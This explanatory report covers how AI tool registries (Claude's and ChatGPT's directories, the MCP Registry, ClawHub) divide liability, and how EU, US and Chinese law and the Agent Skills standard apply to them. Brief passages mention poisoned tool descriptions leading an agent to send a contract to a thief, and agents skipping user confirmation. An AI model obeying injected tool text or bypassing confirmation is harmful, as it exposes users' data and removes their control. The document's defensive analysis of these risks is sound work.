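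A better rule would depend on what the tool can do. An operator could admit unofficial connectors that only read public data, provided the service allows them, and label them clearly as unofficial. It could keep the stricter rule for tools that handle email, payments and private files, where an impostor can do the most damage. Some users would still install excluded email tools, but the operator would no longer give them a reason to look elsewhere for tools that only read public data, such as timetables.

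### How terms of service divide responsibility

| Registry | Operator | Publisher | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's directory | Has no duty to monitor tools | Covers Anthropic's losses from claims about the tool | Uses outside tools at their own risk |
| ChatGPT's directory | May review tools but has no duty to | Is solely responsible for the tool and covers OpenAI's losses from outside claims | Is solely responsible for actions taken through apps |
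| Official MCP Registry | Gives no guarantee of safety | Must not publish malware or mislead people | Should evaluate each server before using it |

An indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses, is worth only as much as the publisher can pay, and an attacker with a throwaway account will pay nothing. OpenAI's identity checks make publishers easier to find but don't ensure that they can pay. The terms also require Anthropic's publishers to investigate reports of vulnerabilities with reasonable care, and OpenAI's to promptly report any vulnerabilities they discover.

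Users can recover very little under these contracts. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) limit the company's total liability to the greater of $100 and the user's last six months of fees. Someone paying, say, $20 a month could recover at most $120, even if a poisoned tool description led Claude to send a valuable contract to a thief. The limit applies only as far as the law allows, and some business products have separate terms. Developers who deal with OpenAI face a similar $100 limit, so a small company whose plugin OpenAI wrongly removed would have little hope of compensation.

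OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, describe third-party apps as "not developed or verified by OpenAI". Later that month, some plugins had a badge reading "OpenAI Verified". OpenAI may be using "verified" in two senses, but a user harmed by a badged plugin could reasonably complain that the badge and the terms conflict.

OpenAI also makes users responsible for overseeing their agents and for what those agents do. That is a lot to expect, given how rarely the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused dangerous commands.

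Loyal Agents, a project that compares AI companies' terms, points out that businesses building agents on someone else's model can accept duties that the model's developer does not. But not all do. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent.

### What European law requires

Three EU laws matter most for tool registries. None was written with registries in mind, so lawyers have to reason by analogy with app stores and ordinary software.

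The Digital Services Act has applied in full since 17 February 2024. If a platform lets consumers make contracts with traders, Article 30 requires it to collect each trader's name, contact details and proof of identity, and to make reasonable efforts to check them. The smallest companies are exempt. The act also requires hosting services to tell publishers why their content was removed if it broke the law or the service's rules. This duty applies even if a contract allows removal "for any reason".

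The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). As The Brussels Times explains in *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must:

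- send an early warning within 24 hours
- send a full notification within 72 hours
- file a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

Most of the act's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. The act has lighter rules for open-source software stewards, organisations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with regulators, but can't be fined under the act. The act generally doesn't cover hobbyists who don't make money from their open-source code. Its recitals, which explain its aims, state that merely hosting software in an open repository doesn't count as putting it on the market. The MCP Registry, which stores only metadata, is therefore unlikely to have a manufacturer's duties.

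The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't careless. A consumer can claim for injury, damaged property, or the loss of data not used for work, so a poisoned tool that deleted family photos could lead to a claim. Purely financial losses don't qualify, such as those from a tool that sent a business contract to a competitor. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability in their terms.

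An online marketplace can also be liable if it leads an average consumer to believe it supplied the product and fails to identify the real supplier within a month of being asked. That gives operators a reason to verify publishers and show clearly who made each tool.

| Law | Fairly settled | Not settled |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Large app stores are online platforms | Whether connecting a free tool counts as making a contract with a trader |
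| Cyber Resilience Act | A commercial MCP server that users install is software under the act | Whether a skill containing only written instructions is covered |
| Product Liability Directive | Commercial software is a product, including software that runs remotely | Whether a text-only skill is software or just information, which the directive excludes |

The question about written skills matters because, as Koc and colleagues found, most ClawHub skills contain no code files. The Cyber Resilience Act covers remote processing mainly when a product depends on it and the product's maker is responsible for it, so a remote MCP server offered on its own may fall outside the act. No published court decision seems to have applied any of the three laws to a registry of AI tools.

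The rules could still change. The European Commission withdrew a proposal for separate AI liability rules in 2025, and EU lawmakers are now split over whether to bring such rules back, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

### American and Chinese law

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which is the main federal protection against misleading labels. In 2014 it accused TRUSTe, a company that issued privacy seals, of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. A registry that promised to recheck its verified tools every year and didn't could face a similar case.

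American operators have more protection from claims about the tools themselves. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields online services from liability for content that others provide. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), a woman sued after losing cryptocurrency to a fake wallet app from Apple's App Store. A federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 barred most of her claims. It didn't bar her claims about Apple's own statements that the store was safe, but those failed because they lacked detail. The ruling isn't binding precedent, but it suggests that an operator takes a greater legal risk by promising safety than by listing a bad tool.

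China regulates app distribution more directly. Rules revised in 2022 require platforms that distribute mobile apps to verify publishers' real identities and review apps before listing them. It is less clear how these rules apply to catalogues of MCP servers such as Baidu's MCP World, since a server isn't a mobile app in the usual sense.

### Standards and the transfer of Agent Skills

Voluntary guidance fills some of the gaps. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, published a list of the ten main security risks for AI agents in December 2025. One entry covers supply chains, including malicious or altered tools. In its 2023 framework for managing AI risks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations to have policies for outside software and plans for when it fails. Neither document sets a test that a tool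 must pass to earn a particular tier.

The Agentic AI Foundation could have more direct influence because it now hosts the standards that many tools follow. On 22 October 2026 Anthropic gave it Agent Skills, the standard that defines a skill's format. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), the donation included the standard's name, logo, GitHub organisation and web domain. By then, more than 70 agent platforms supported the standard, and users had installed skills nearly 280 million times.

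The transfer changed who controls the format but did not change who polices the skills. OpenClaw still moderates ClawHub, and Vercel still runs Skills.sh. Jones explains in *Agent Skills* that engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies will maintain the standard as individuals, and a steering committee drawn from several companies will guide it. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) says this kind of arrangement prevents any single company from controlling the outcome. Anthropic keeps considerable influence, though, because its employee David Soria Parra is a lead maintainer of both Agent Skills and the Model Context Protocol.

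Anthropic has proposed that the project's early work include security guidance for people who write and install skills. Changes to the format might achieve more. For example, the maintainers could require agents to treat the `allowed-tools` field as a limit on which tools a skill can use. Some agents currently treat it as permission to skip confirmation. The maintainers could also add a standard place for a signature, so that any platform could check who published a skill, whichever registry it came from.
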